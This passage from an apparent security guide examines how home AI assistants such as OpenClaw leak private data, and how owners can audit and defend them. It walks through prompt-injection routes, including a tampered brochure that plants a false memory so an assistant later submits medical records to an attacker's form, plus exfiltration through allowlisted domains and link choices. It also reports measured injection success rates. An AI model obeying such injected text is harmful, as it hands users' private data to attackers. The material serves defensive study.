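NemoClaw's sandbox blocked several attacks on the host computer, but not the attacks in this table, because the people and skills it needed to keep apart were all using the same assistant inside the sandbox. An owner could easily assume that "sandboxed" meant they were separated from each other.

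Repeating the test with a better model, GPT-5.5, made some difference. On IronClaw, the model found the other user's secret but returned it in censored form. On OpenClaw, the leaks between users and between skills both still occurred. The tests used versions from around April 2026, and later releases may behave differently.

OpenClaw is designed for a single trusted owner, so its developers could fairly object to the tests with two users. But OpenClaw can join messaging services where several people may write to it, and owners may not realise that this breaks the assumption. If Ruth let Colin message her assistant, she should expect that he could obtain anything she had told it. The objection doesn't apply to leaks between skills, because one owner may well install skills from several strangers.

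Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each person a separate session store and working folder, and running each skill in a fresh context with only the data it needs. This would stop many accidental leaks but make some useful combinations of skills harder. For example, a budgeting skill could read the totals saved by a bill-filing skill only if the owner allowed it.

### Logs as a way out

The assistant can also be the unintended reader of its own log. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in SafeClawArena, a set of 406 attack tests. An assistant records its activity, including login credentials, in a log. When the user later makes a harmless request that leads the assistant to read the log, the credentials end up in its answer.

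The researchers put marked, fake credentials in the assistant's workspace and searched nine possible outputs for them, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and the log. The 146 data-leak tests covered logs, credentials saved as plain text and workspaces shared by several agents, along with more direct routes such as email. The table compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a related program with more security features. The leakage score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means nothing leaked, and gives more weight to serious leaks.

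| Model | Attack success on OpenClaw | Score on OpenClaw | Attack success on SeClaw | Score on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 0.43 | 14.4% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 0.58 | 41.1% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 0.67 | 17.1% | 0.94 |

On SeClaw, more attacks succeeded against Gemini and Opus, but both models had better leakage scores, so whether SeClaw helped them depends on the measure. On OpenClaw, Opus lost a third of the possible points even though only 8.2% of attacks counted as successful. The success rate must therefore leave out many partial leaks, and an owner who saw only the 8.2% would underestimate how much leaked.

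Models also differed greatly on SeClaw's log test alone, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. Removing credentials before they enter the log would protect users of either model. Turning logging off would too, but the owner would then have no record of what the assistant had done.

### OpenClaw's control port

OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, receives commands through a network port, a numbered address at which a program accepts connections. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the gateway passes messages between the assistant and its connected services and controls which people and devices have access. Anyone who takes over the gateway may be able to use every account connected to the assistant.

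By default, the port accepts connections only from the same computer. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, explains that some owners open it to the internet because they want to reach their assistant from anywhere. They rent a server and change the setting that limits connections. OpenClaw's remaining checks then obstruct them, so some turn off the check on which device is connecting. Others put a second program in front of the gateway to forward outside requests, which makes those requests appear to come from the same computer. OpenClaw still required a password or token for outside connections, but it accepted one a single letter long.

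Attackers look for such ports. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server, who recorded the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to send commands straight to the gateway. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 121, including seven critical ones, concerned the gateway's control interface. An exposed gateway running an old version may therefore be vulnerable even with a strong password.

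### Why the counts of exposed gateways differ

Estimates of how many OpenClaw gateways were reachable from the internet in early 2026 range from about 20,000 to over 500,000. The earliest large count is in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, and Cruz published another soon afterwards. Figures from a third company, SecurityScorecard, kept rising, from an early total in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* to a later one in a reposted news article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Two other figures are second-hand. Longform.social attributes one to Censys, and the other appears in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents.

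| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Instances with one of two web page titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | All distinct instances seen during the period, on the default port only |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | About 9 February | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, in the reposted article | February | Over 135,000 | Instances |
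| Censys, according to longform.social | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances recognised by their responses |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | Instances "reported as internet-facing" |

Part of the difference is real growth, as Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The methods also differed. Cruz counted every instance seen over 13 days, including any that had already gone offline, so that total should be higher than the number online on a single day. But Bitsight's daily scans missed gateways that didn't use the default port. Censys searched for page titles containing Moltbot and Clawdbot, names the project had dropped by 30 January, so it may have missed some of the newest installations.

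The choice of unit matters too. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 addresses, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower.

None of this satisfactorily explains why two figures from late March differ by a factor of eight. *ASTELD* takes its figure from other reports, not from its own scan of the internet. The figure attributed to Censys is also second-hand, but it is the better of the two because it comes with some description of the method. Neither figure reliably shows how many gateways are exposed today.

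Most of the exposed gateways Censys found still required a token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a research survey, cites scans that found over 900 gateways with no authentication, which leaked access keys and conversation histories. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option of running without a password or token, but Cruz found that people were still installing the previous version.

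The share with known vulnerabilities is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as letting attackers run their own commands. That is 45% of the addresses or 32% of the instances, but the company also said that 63% of deployments were vulnerable. The 63% presumably includes other weaknesses or uses a different total.

User reports suggest that such problems are common. The October 2026 study *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* classified 521 weaknesses that people described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access problems, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, and injection of all kinds made up 16.7%. Users may notice an open control panel more easily than a successful prompt injection, so these shares don't show which causes more harm.

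If Ruth used OpenClaw, she could reach it through a messaging service, so she would have little reason to open its port to the internet. If she wanted the control panel on her phone, a private network limited to her own devices would be safer than opening the port, though she would have to set it up and maintain it. A port that accepts only local connections is still an incidental channel, because other programs on her laptop can connect to it. The password protects her from those programs only if they can't read the file where OpenClaw stores it.

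## How paths that are safe alone become unsafe together

An assistant that reads private files becomes dangerous when it is also connected to a path that brings in strangers' text and a path that sends messages. On its own, the first path can't carry anything out, and the second does little harm unless someone hostile influences the messages. With both connected, Ruth's assistant might leak her mother's medical papers even if she closed every port on her laptop and read her bill-filing skill line by line.

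### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison gave this combination a name in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that an owner should never combine:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

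Data can get out in many ways, such as when the assistant loads an image from a website or when the owner clicks a link the assistant shows them. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public comments written by strangers, open private projects and publish changes that anyone could see.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. These conditions closely resemble the trifecta's, with several differences.

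| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What it can do | Send data out | Send data out or change state |
| Harm in view | Data theft | Data theft and unwanted actions |
| Period covered | None stated | One session, until the agent starts again with a fresh context window |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

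An email that gets Ruth's assistant to delete her mailbox doesn't need the whole trifecta, because no data leaves, but it does break Meta's Rule of Two. Meta's conditions therefore cover more attacks, though its remedy is more lenient.

In *New prompt injection papers*, a November 2025 post, Willison objected that the diagram for Meta's Agents Rule of Two marks the pair [A] (processing untrusted input) and [C] (changing state or communicating externally) as safe. An assistant without private data can still do damage if a hostile page influences what it changes. Meta partly concedes this by saying that the rule doesn't cover problems such as spam.

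Meta's reliance on human approval is a bigger weakness. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a programming session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% refused it. People may see fewer prompts and read them more carefully when an assistant handles household chores, but the refusal rate is low enough to make approval a poor defence on its own.

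### The household as a graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. In Ruth's household the nodes are people, stores, tools and the assistant, and an edge from one node to another means that information can pass in that direction. Write *x* ⇝ *y* if some chain of edges leads from *x* to *y*. For an outsider *o*, the assistant *a*, a private store *p* and a place *r* that the outsider can read, a leak is possible when

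*o* ⇝ *a*  and  *p* ⇝ *a* ⇝ *r*

The first route lets the outsider's text influence the assistant. The second takes private data through the assistant to somewhere the outsider can read it. The text has to reach the assistant before the assistant sends the data, but it can arrive weeks earlier.

In this example, the care agency is the outsider. Its text can reach the assistant by email, through the shared folder or on a web page. The assistant can read at least four private stores: the mailbox, the documents on the laptop, the memory file and the pages behind Ruth's bank login. It can send data to the agency by email or through a web form. These combine into 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible leaks. Disconnecting the shared folder removes eight of them, and blocking web forms removes 12. A third way to send data would add 12 more, which is easy to overlook when judging a new connection by itself.

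The graph also shows a weakness in one of Meta's examples. Meta suggests that an email assistant may read private mail and send replies if it processes only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Colin would pass that test, but the graph has an edge from the care agency to him, so his emails can contain the agency's text.

Such a graph goes out of date. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that 931 of the 2,517 ChatGPT and Claude connectors tracked by the security company PromptArmor changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which could destroy data. An owner who connected Dropbox to read files may have gained several edges in the graph without doing anything.

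An edge shows only that information can pass, so the graph doesn't measure how often a model would follow a hostile instruction. It can also omit channels that nobody knows about, including incidental ones such as caches.

### A leak through a file, a memory and a browser

Suppose someone has tampered with the care agency's brochure and can read what visitors enter in a form on the agency's website.

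1. The agency emails the brochure to Colin, who saves it in the shared folder.
2. Ruth asks for a summary of new files, and the assistant reads the brochure.
3. Hostile text in the brochure leads the assistant to save a false note: the family sends its care paperwork through the agency's online form.
4. A week later, Ruth asks the assistant to renew her mother's care plan. The harness loads the note.
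5. The assistant uses the local MCP server to find the relevant papers, including medical records.
6. It opens the form in Ruth's browser, enters the details and submits them. The attacker reads them.

Every step in this route has an ordinary use. Colin shares files, the assistant remembers how the family does things, and people routinely send medical details to care agencies. An approval prompt at the last step would show the name of an agency Ruth knows.

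Removing any one edge on the route would stop this leak. Without memory, for instance, the brochure could affect only the evening's summary. But an attacker who got the assistant to search the documents and open the form that same evening wouldn't need memory.

### What PASB measured

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes several steps of this kind in its Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB), a set of tests run on OpenClaw. The tests cover outside content, tool results and memory, and use planted secrets so that the researchers can detect a leak.

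In the main test, the result of the assistant's first tool call contained a hostile instruction to use a second, unrelated skill. The researchers chose 131 skills that could do harm, such as sending email or transferring money, and counted an attack as successful if the assistant called the one the attacker intended. They also tried two defences that only change the prompt: delimiters, which mark where outside text begins and ends, and a "sandwich", which surrounds the prompt with protective wording. These are the results for the strongest attack.

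| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |

The memory tests used 160 cases. Without a defence, attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory in 54.0% to 62.5% of cases and changed a marked item in 60.4% to 71.5%, depending on the model. The changes came from commands in the user's own input, so they are weak evidence of what a stranger's file could do.

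All three models are old and fairly weak, and current ones would probably do much better. Each test used different cases and started fresh, so multiplying the rates wouldn't give the chance of a complete leak. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), found no benchmark that runs an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. The evidence on whole routes therefore comes mostly from demonstrations.

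### When a rule covers only one session

Meta applies its rule to each session separately, which creates a gap when an assistant has memory. Consider two sessions.

In session one, the assistant reads new email from strangers and saves a note, with no access to older mail or private files. It has property [A] and, if saving a note counts as changing state, [C], which the rule permits.

Session two starts with a fresh context window. The assistant loads the note, reads private files and sends a message, so it has [B] and [C]. If the harness treats memory as the owner's own text, the rule permits this session too, even though a stranger's words have influenced an assistant that can read private files and send messages.

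Meta's text doesn't mention memory. Its definition of a new session works only if nothing from an earlier context gets loaded into the new one. One way to repair the rule is to label every note based on any text from an outsider. A session then has property [A] if it reads outside text directly or loads a labeled note. Under this rule, session two has all three properties and needs supervision. If the label is lost when the assistant writes the note, the harness can't detect that session two needs supervision. The only other repair is to stop session one from saving anything, but then the assistant can't learn from mail at all.

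Private data needs a label for the same reason. An assistant with [A] and [B] might save an account number in a note without sending it anywhere. A later session with [A] and [C] has no access to private files, but if it loads the note, it can send the number out. Each stored item therefore needs separate labels for untrusted and private content, and anything made from several items has to inherit all their labels.

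### Labels that survive a summary

The label often disappears when a model summarises what it has read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models that wrote memories from web pages and other outside content. In tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, travel and office work, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented the outside content as the user's own history or habits. A filter that looks for hostile wording would find little to flag in a sentence such as "the user normally resumes this workflow".

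Their remedy keeps the label outside the text, where the model can't change it. It ranks sources from unknown and external up to confirmed by the user, and gives each claim in a memory the rank of its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min{authority(source) : the source supports the claim}

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares this rank with the risk of the action. An external memory is enough to allow reading, but a payment, a message or a password change requires something the user has confirmed. In invented cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the unauthorised action went through 93.3% of the time without a defence and 0% of the time with this one.

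The zero result follows almost directly from the design, since the researchers assumed the platform had labelled every source and action correctly. The experiment is better evidence of how readily models lose track of the source than of how well the defence would work in a real assistant.

A digital signature on each memory wouldn't solve the problem. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that the assistant really did write the summary, so its signature is genuine. Their system also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, estimates how strongly, and passes on the untrusted label if the influence exceeds a threshold. This avoids marking a memory as untrusted because of a source that barely affected it, but the label can be lost over repeated rewriting. In one test, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, so by the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>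 ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would lose the label by then, and Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 or lower for chains of that length. Xu and colleagues' method of taking the minimum doesn't have this weakness.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, stops untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" idea, in which one model plans without ever seeing untrusted text and a second model reads that text but can't use tools. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to email Colin the total from the care agency's latest invoice.

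1. The planning model sees only Ruth's request. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to Colin's address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the total, it gives the invoice to the reading model, which returns a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, a policy written in code checks the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

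Text in the invoice can't add a recipient, because the program already exists when the reading model opens the file, but it can still produce a false total. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the design, explains that the labels are there to limit what an attacker can do through such values, because separation protects only the choice of actions.

Tracking every value is difficult, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a case that CaMeL misses. A program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, even though it now reveals the balance. The paper presents an alternative with machine-checked proofs that labels follow data through any program written in its language.

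Planning first is harder when the assistant works by looking at a screen, because the planner can't know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for likely situations in advance. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

These plans blocked injected commands but did not prevent what the researchers call branch steering. Most plans include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the reading model then clicks, following the plan. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

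### Fixed limits on destinations

A simpler defence restricts where data can go. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making an assistant much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort an answer, but it can't make the model lift the limit, which is enforced in code. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and removed some functionality.

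Limits of this kind fail when a permitted destination leads somewhere else. Three cases from 2026, all described in Willison's notes, show how:

- Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own programming interface. An attacker with an account there could have Claude upload the victim's files to it.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails contacted outside websites when the user opened them, and the requests could carry data.
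- Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. A hostile site used the last category to have Claude spell out the user's name, city and employer through its choice of links. Anthropic has since removed that category.

In the graph, the developers had checked the first edge out of the assistant but missed a later one. In the Copilot case, the assistant sent a message to its owner, which looks like the safest action an assistant can take.

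Some destinations also have to stay open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can make it send private data in a plausible message. Ruth's assistant sometimes has to write to the care agency, so a list of approved recipients can't keep her mother's records from the agency. That requires checking what each message contains and where the contents came from.

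### Is a restricted assistant still useful?

Measurements vary widely on how much usefulness an assistant loses when it can't combine reading strangers' mail, using private documents and sending replies. These tasks are most of what people want from an assistant, so a rule against combining them can seem to rule out the product.

| Defence | Test | Protection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with its policies, as Garby and colleagues ran it | AgentDojo banking tasks | Not compared here | About half that of CaMeL without policies |
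| Garby and colleagues' own agent | AgentDojo banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded | Similar to CaMeL without policies |
| Foerster and colleagues' planner | OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks | Injected commands blocked, branch steering possible | Up to 57% of the unrestricted performance of leading models |

Two further results from the second half of 2026 suggest a much smaller loss in task performance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that enforcing its limits on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced task success on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lost at most three points on any of eight benchmarks. It draws a graph much like the one for Ruth's household, with untrusted and private sources at one end and a harmful action at the other. Just before a tool runs, it looks for the lowest-weight set of edges to cut to separate the two ends. Past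 events can't be undone, so the cut usually means blocking the call. PACE also checks the call against what the user asked for. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14.

The three-point figure comes from tests of a looser version, which can restore a blocked call if it fits the user's request. The proven guarantee applies to a strict version that always keeps cut routes blocked, and the figure for that version might be considerably larger. Most of the protection came from checking requests rather than from cutting routes.

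A different reply to the objection is that good models no longer need such limits. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in its automatic approval mode, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This strong result weakens the case for strict limits if it holds up elsewhere, since Meta proposed its rule only until models could resist injection. But even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. A rate that low could still matter, because an attacker can email thousands of people. *Bounded Agents* also cites a larger test in which all 13 leading models sometimes complied, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Willison would like to believe Anthropic's result but wants independent confirmation.

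The objection holds for some chores. An assistant that plans before reading can't follow a request such as "do whatever the agency's letter asks", because the steps depend on the letter's contents. It can handle the dental appointment, since Ruth's request already implies the plan: read the proposed time, check the calendar, update it and reply to the same address. A false time would be a nuisance, but it couldn't make the assistant send her mother's records anywhere.

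Ruth can't add CaMeL to a finished product herself, but she can stop the assistant that reads the shared folder from saving memories, and require her approval only when private papers are about to go to someone outside the family. These changes would have interrupted the brochure attack at two points, and the assistant would still handle summaries, bills and appointments much as before.

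## How to audit an assistant's access

Ruth can cut a route only if she knows it exists, and the permission screens she clicked through months ago won't show her every route. Before she starts an access audit, she has to decide whom she wants to keep out. The audit then has six steps: list the routes, record what each one allows, mark those that lead from outsiders to private data and out again, test the marked routes, cut or narrow them, and repeat the process after every change.

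### Whom an audit covers

An assistant may ignore malicious instructions in a brochure but still keep its memory in a file that a repair technician can read. Chung and Badhe therefore require each audit to state which of seven access classes it covers. The examples and the last column apply their classes to Ruth.

| Class | Who it means | Example for Ruth | Does her audit cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
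| A0 | An author of content the assistant reads | The care agency | Yes |
| A1 | An app with ordinary permissions | Other programs on her laptop | Partly |
| A2 | A person or service that receives what a tool sends | The grocery company | Yes, until the data leaves |
| A3 | Someone who shares the device | A visitor who borrows her unlocked laptop | No |
| A4 | An administrator, repair technician or forensic examiner | A repair shop | No |
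| A5 | An operator who sees data sent off the device | The model provider | Only what it documents |
| A6 | Malware without administrator rights | A password stealer hidden in a skill | No |

A good result against one class of attacker doesn't show that the assistant is safe from a stronger one. If Ruth finds that hostile emails can't make her assistant send out documents, that is evidence about A0 but not about the repair shop. The classes also leave out a vendor that deliberately steals data or forges evidence, and an attacker who controls the whole operating system. Ruth couldn't trust any settings page in those cases.

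### Listing the paths

Ruth shouldn't begin by asking the assistant what it can reach. The model would answer from its context, which may not mention a forgotten permission and may contain a false memory. She has five better sources:

- The assistant's settings show connected folders, skills, plugins, MCP servers and scheduled tasks.
- Each online account has its own page of connected apps, which also lists assistants she has stopped using.
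- Configuration files show which servers start with the harness and which tools run without approval.
- The computer's list of running processes shows what the assistant has actually started.
- A list of open ports shows which programs accept connections, and whether other devices can reach them.

These sources overlap, and disagreements between them are often the most useful findings. For example, a server that is running but missing from the settings needs an explanation.

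Official guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which advises individuals as well as businesses, also recommends keeping an inventory of enabled plugins and connectors and restricting who can add them. It recommends giving an assistant the fewest tools and permissions that will do the job, setting expiry dates for memories, and capping tool calls and spending in case the assistant gets stuck in a loop. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to check that these controls work.

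Suppose Ruth's search turns up three paths that were missing from the first table of her household.

| Path | Who can write to it | Who can read from it | Authority the assistant uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | The local MCP server, which copies text from her documents | Programs running as Ruth | Ruth's user account |
| Transcripts and logs | The harness, which copies in text from mail and web pages | Programs running as Ruth, and anyone she sends a log to | Ruth's user account |
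| Overnight mailbox check | Anyone who has Ruth's address | The model provider, and later sessions if it saves a note | Ruth's mail account |

OpenClaw keeps much of this in its state folder, which holds settings, login tokens, installed plugins and full session transcripts. The folder may also hold copies of files that the assistant handled in its sandbox. OpenClaw advises owners to assume that anything in the folder may contain secrets.

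### Recording what persists

Ruth's tables already record the writers, readers and authority for each path. She now adds separate entries for what persists and how to revoke access, because revoking access rarely removes what the assistant has already copied. If she disconnects her mailbox, notes about her mail stay in the memory file. If she deletes a note, the conversation that produced it may remain in a transcript.

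Some entries will stay blank. Chung and Badhe score a control as absent only if there is evidence that it is absent, and otherwise mark it "undetermined". Ruth should treat an undetermined entry as an open question, not as a pass.

She then marks every path that brings in text from outsiders, reaches private data or can send data out, as in the graph of her household. Mail, the shared folder and the signed-in browser get all three marks, so she deals with those first.

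### Four harmless tests

A settings page shows what should happen. Ruth can check what does happen with invented information that would do no harm if it leaked.

In the first test, the auditor puts a file containing an invented phrase in a folder the assistant shouldn't be able to read, and a file with a different phrase in a folder it may read. She then gives the assistant tasks for which both files would be useful and searches its replies, drafts and tool log for the phrases. The second file is needed because, if neither phrase appears, the assistant may not have looked. If the test passes, she should also check whether the model refused to read the forbidden file or the operating system blocked it, since different wording could change the model's response but wouldn't get past the operating system.

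One audit run without violations isn't enough. Chung and Badhe give an example with 48 chances to use forbidden material and no violations, and call it inconclusive unless the auditor has fixed the test's coverage in advance and repeated the test after a change. If the 48 chances were independent, a true violation rate of about 6% would still produce no violations one time in 20.

The second test checks deletion. Ruth tells the assistant that her favourite tea is an invented brand, confirms in a new session that it remembers, and deletes the memory. After two days she looks for the brand everywhere the assistant might have copied it. Chung and Badhe's score for this is

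deletion score = places where the item is gone / places checked

If the brand is gone from the memory file, the search index and the cache but remains in a transcript and a log, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Any unexplained copy counts as a failure, even with a high score. Ruth should also ask about tea in several ways, including through a task such as writing a shopping list. If the assistant names the brand, she can ask the same question from an account that never had the memory, to rule out a lucky guess.

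In the third test, Ruth checks whether one program can read a note saved by another. She has the bill-filing skill save a marked note in its scratch folder, then starts a separate task with the document-search server and asks for the note. She should save the note first because some models in the Tampere experiments shared data only when the store already held something. If the server can read the note, she should assume it can also read bank statements left in the same folder.

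The fourth test compares tool definitions over time. When Ruth approves an MCP server, she saves the full list of tools it offers, including descriptions and input schemas, and compares it with a fresh copy each month. A developer's tool or a short script can fetch the list. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, shows whether anything has changed, but she has to read the new wording to judge whether the change matters. This test catches a server that rewrites its descriptions after approval, but it would miss a change made only in the server's code, as in postmark-mcp.

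Chung and Badhe specified their tests but didn't run them. They recommend separately measuring whether the assistant still completes its tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass every privacy test.

### FORGETMENOT: what commercial assistants remember

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is a large-scale counterpart to the deletion test. It audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika (a companion chatbot) in June and July 2026, using free accounts.

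The researchers invented two people, each with about 83 personal details ranging from home address to medical history. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. A program then brought up these details naturally in ordinary conversations with each assistant, without asking it to remember them. Afterwards they looked at the assistant's visible memory list, asked what it remembered in general, and asked about each detail in turn. They did this with all memory on, with the chat history deleted, and with both the chat history and the saved memory deleted.

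The first three columns of figures show the share of details revealed after the researchers deleted the chat history but kept saved memory. The last column shows the share of answers that still disclosed a detail 48 hours after the researchers deleted everything, averaged over four tests.

| Assistant | In the visible memory list | When asked what it remembers | When asked about each detail | After full deletion |
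|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the share of details shown in the memory lists was 21 percentage points lower than the share revealed by specific questions. The paper's summary describes this gap as "around 20%", which understates it, because the lists showed only about half of what the assistants could repeat. An owner who deletes the embarrassing entries from the list may therefore miss many others. Only Claude's list showed the same share of details as its answers.

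The wording of the question also mattered. Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly but revealed it in response to another kind of prompt, so Ruth should ask about her tea in more than one way.

Some details may have come from chats that the service hadn't finished deleting, so the gap doesn't prove that vendors keep a second, hidden memory. When the researchers asked about each detail after full deletion, Copilot disclosed it in 23.8% of answers on accounts trained with ordinary conversations, but in only 1.9% on accounts trained with pasted text. With only two invented people, it is hard to tell whether that difference is real. Deletion may also take longer than 48 hours, so a leak at that point doesn't show that the data stays forever.

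In a separate test, the pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this" and was followed by a request to summarise or rewrite it. The share of details stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Someone who pastes in an old email for a rewrite could easily include such a phrase by accident.

Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send emails to an outside recipient with all its memory switched on. The emails disclosed 59 details (71%) that the current conversation hadn't mentioned, including health information. The other assistants didn't send emails on their own in these tests, so the result applies only to Gemini. It still means Ruth should include memory when she lists the information that could leave through her mail account.

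### How far to trust a scanner

Ruth could also scan her bill-filing skill. A scanner catches some share *r* of malicious skills and wrongly flags some share *f* of harmless ones. A flag should multiply her estimate of the odds that the skill is malicious by *r*/*f*, and a clean result should multiply it by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). A result with a multiplier near 1 gives her almost no information about the skill.

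Three papers show how much these numbers depend on the set-up. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested two scanners, SkillFortify and a local configuration of Cisco's scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner with Qwen3 8B, a small language model. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced SkillFortify and tested it on its developers' own collection.

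| Scanner | Tested in | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Odds multiplier after a flag | Odds multiplier after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, local | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% | 16 | 0.94 |
| Cisco with Qwen3 8B | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55.3% | 42.1% | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| SkillFortify | Its developers' collection | 92.6% | 0% | No finite value | 0.07 |

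Cisco's local configuration rarely raises an alarm, so a flag from it is worth taking seriously, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a skill is safe. With the small model, Cisco's tool flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills. SkillFortify did very well in its developers' test but poorly in the independent one. The developers acknowledge that they generated their harmless examples to contain no malicious behaviour, which makes false alarms less likely than on a real marketplace. Simple pattern matching also made all 250 detections in the developers' test, and the tool's more elaborate analysis of information flow added none.

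Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard shows the same contrast. On its developers' leaderboard, in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the best models score above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. On one of the collections that Yang and colleagues used, the scanner caught 72.6% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6, 47.4% with GPT-5.4 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. Yang and colleagues also found mistakes in the test data, tracing 65 apparent misses to six skills that earlier researchers had wrongly labelled malicious.

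According to *Context Matters* (2026), between 3.79% and 13.76% of skills on the marketplace Skills.sh fail a security scan, depending on the scanner, so the choice of scanner alone can more than triple the apparent danger. We can't tell from these figures which scanner is right, because nobody has checked every skill. For MCP servers, the scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote missed more than half of their poisoned tools.

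Ruth's skill is short, so she will learn more by reading it than by running a scanner on it. If the scanner flags something, that would be a reason to look again, but a clean result wouldn't justify installing a skill she hasn't read.

### Cutting and narrowing Ruth's paths

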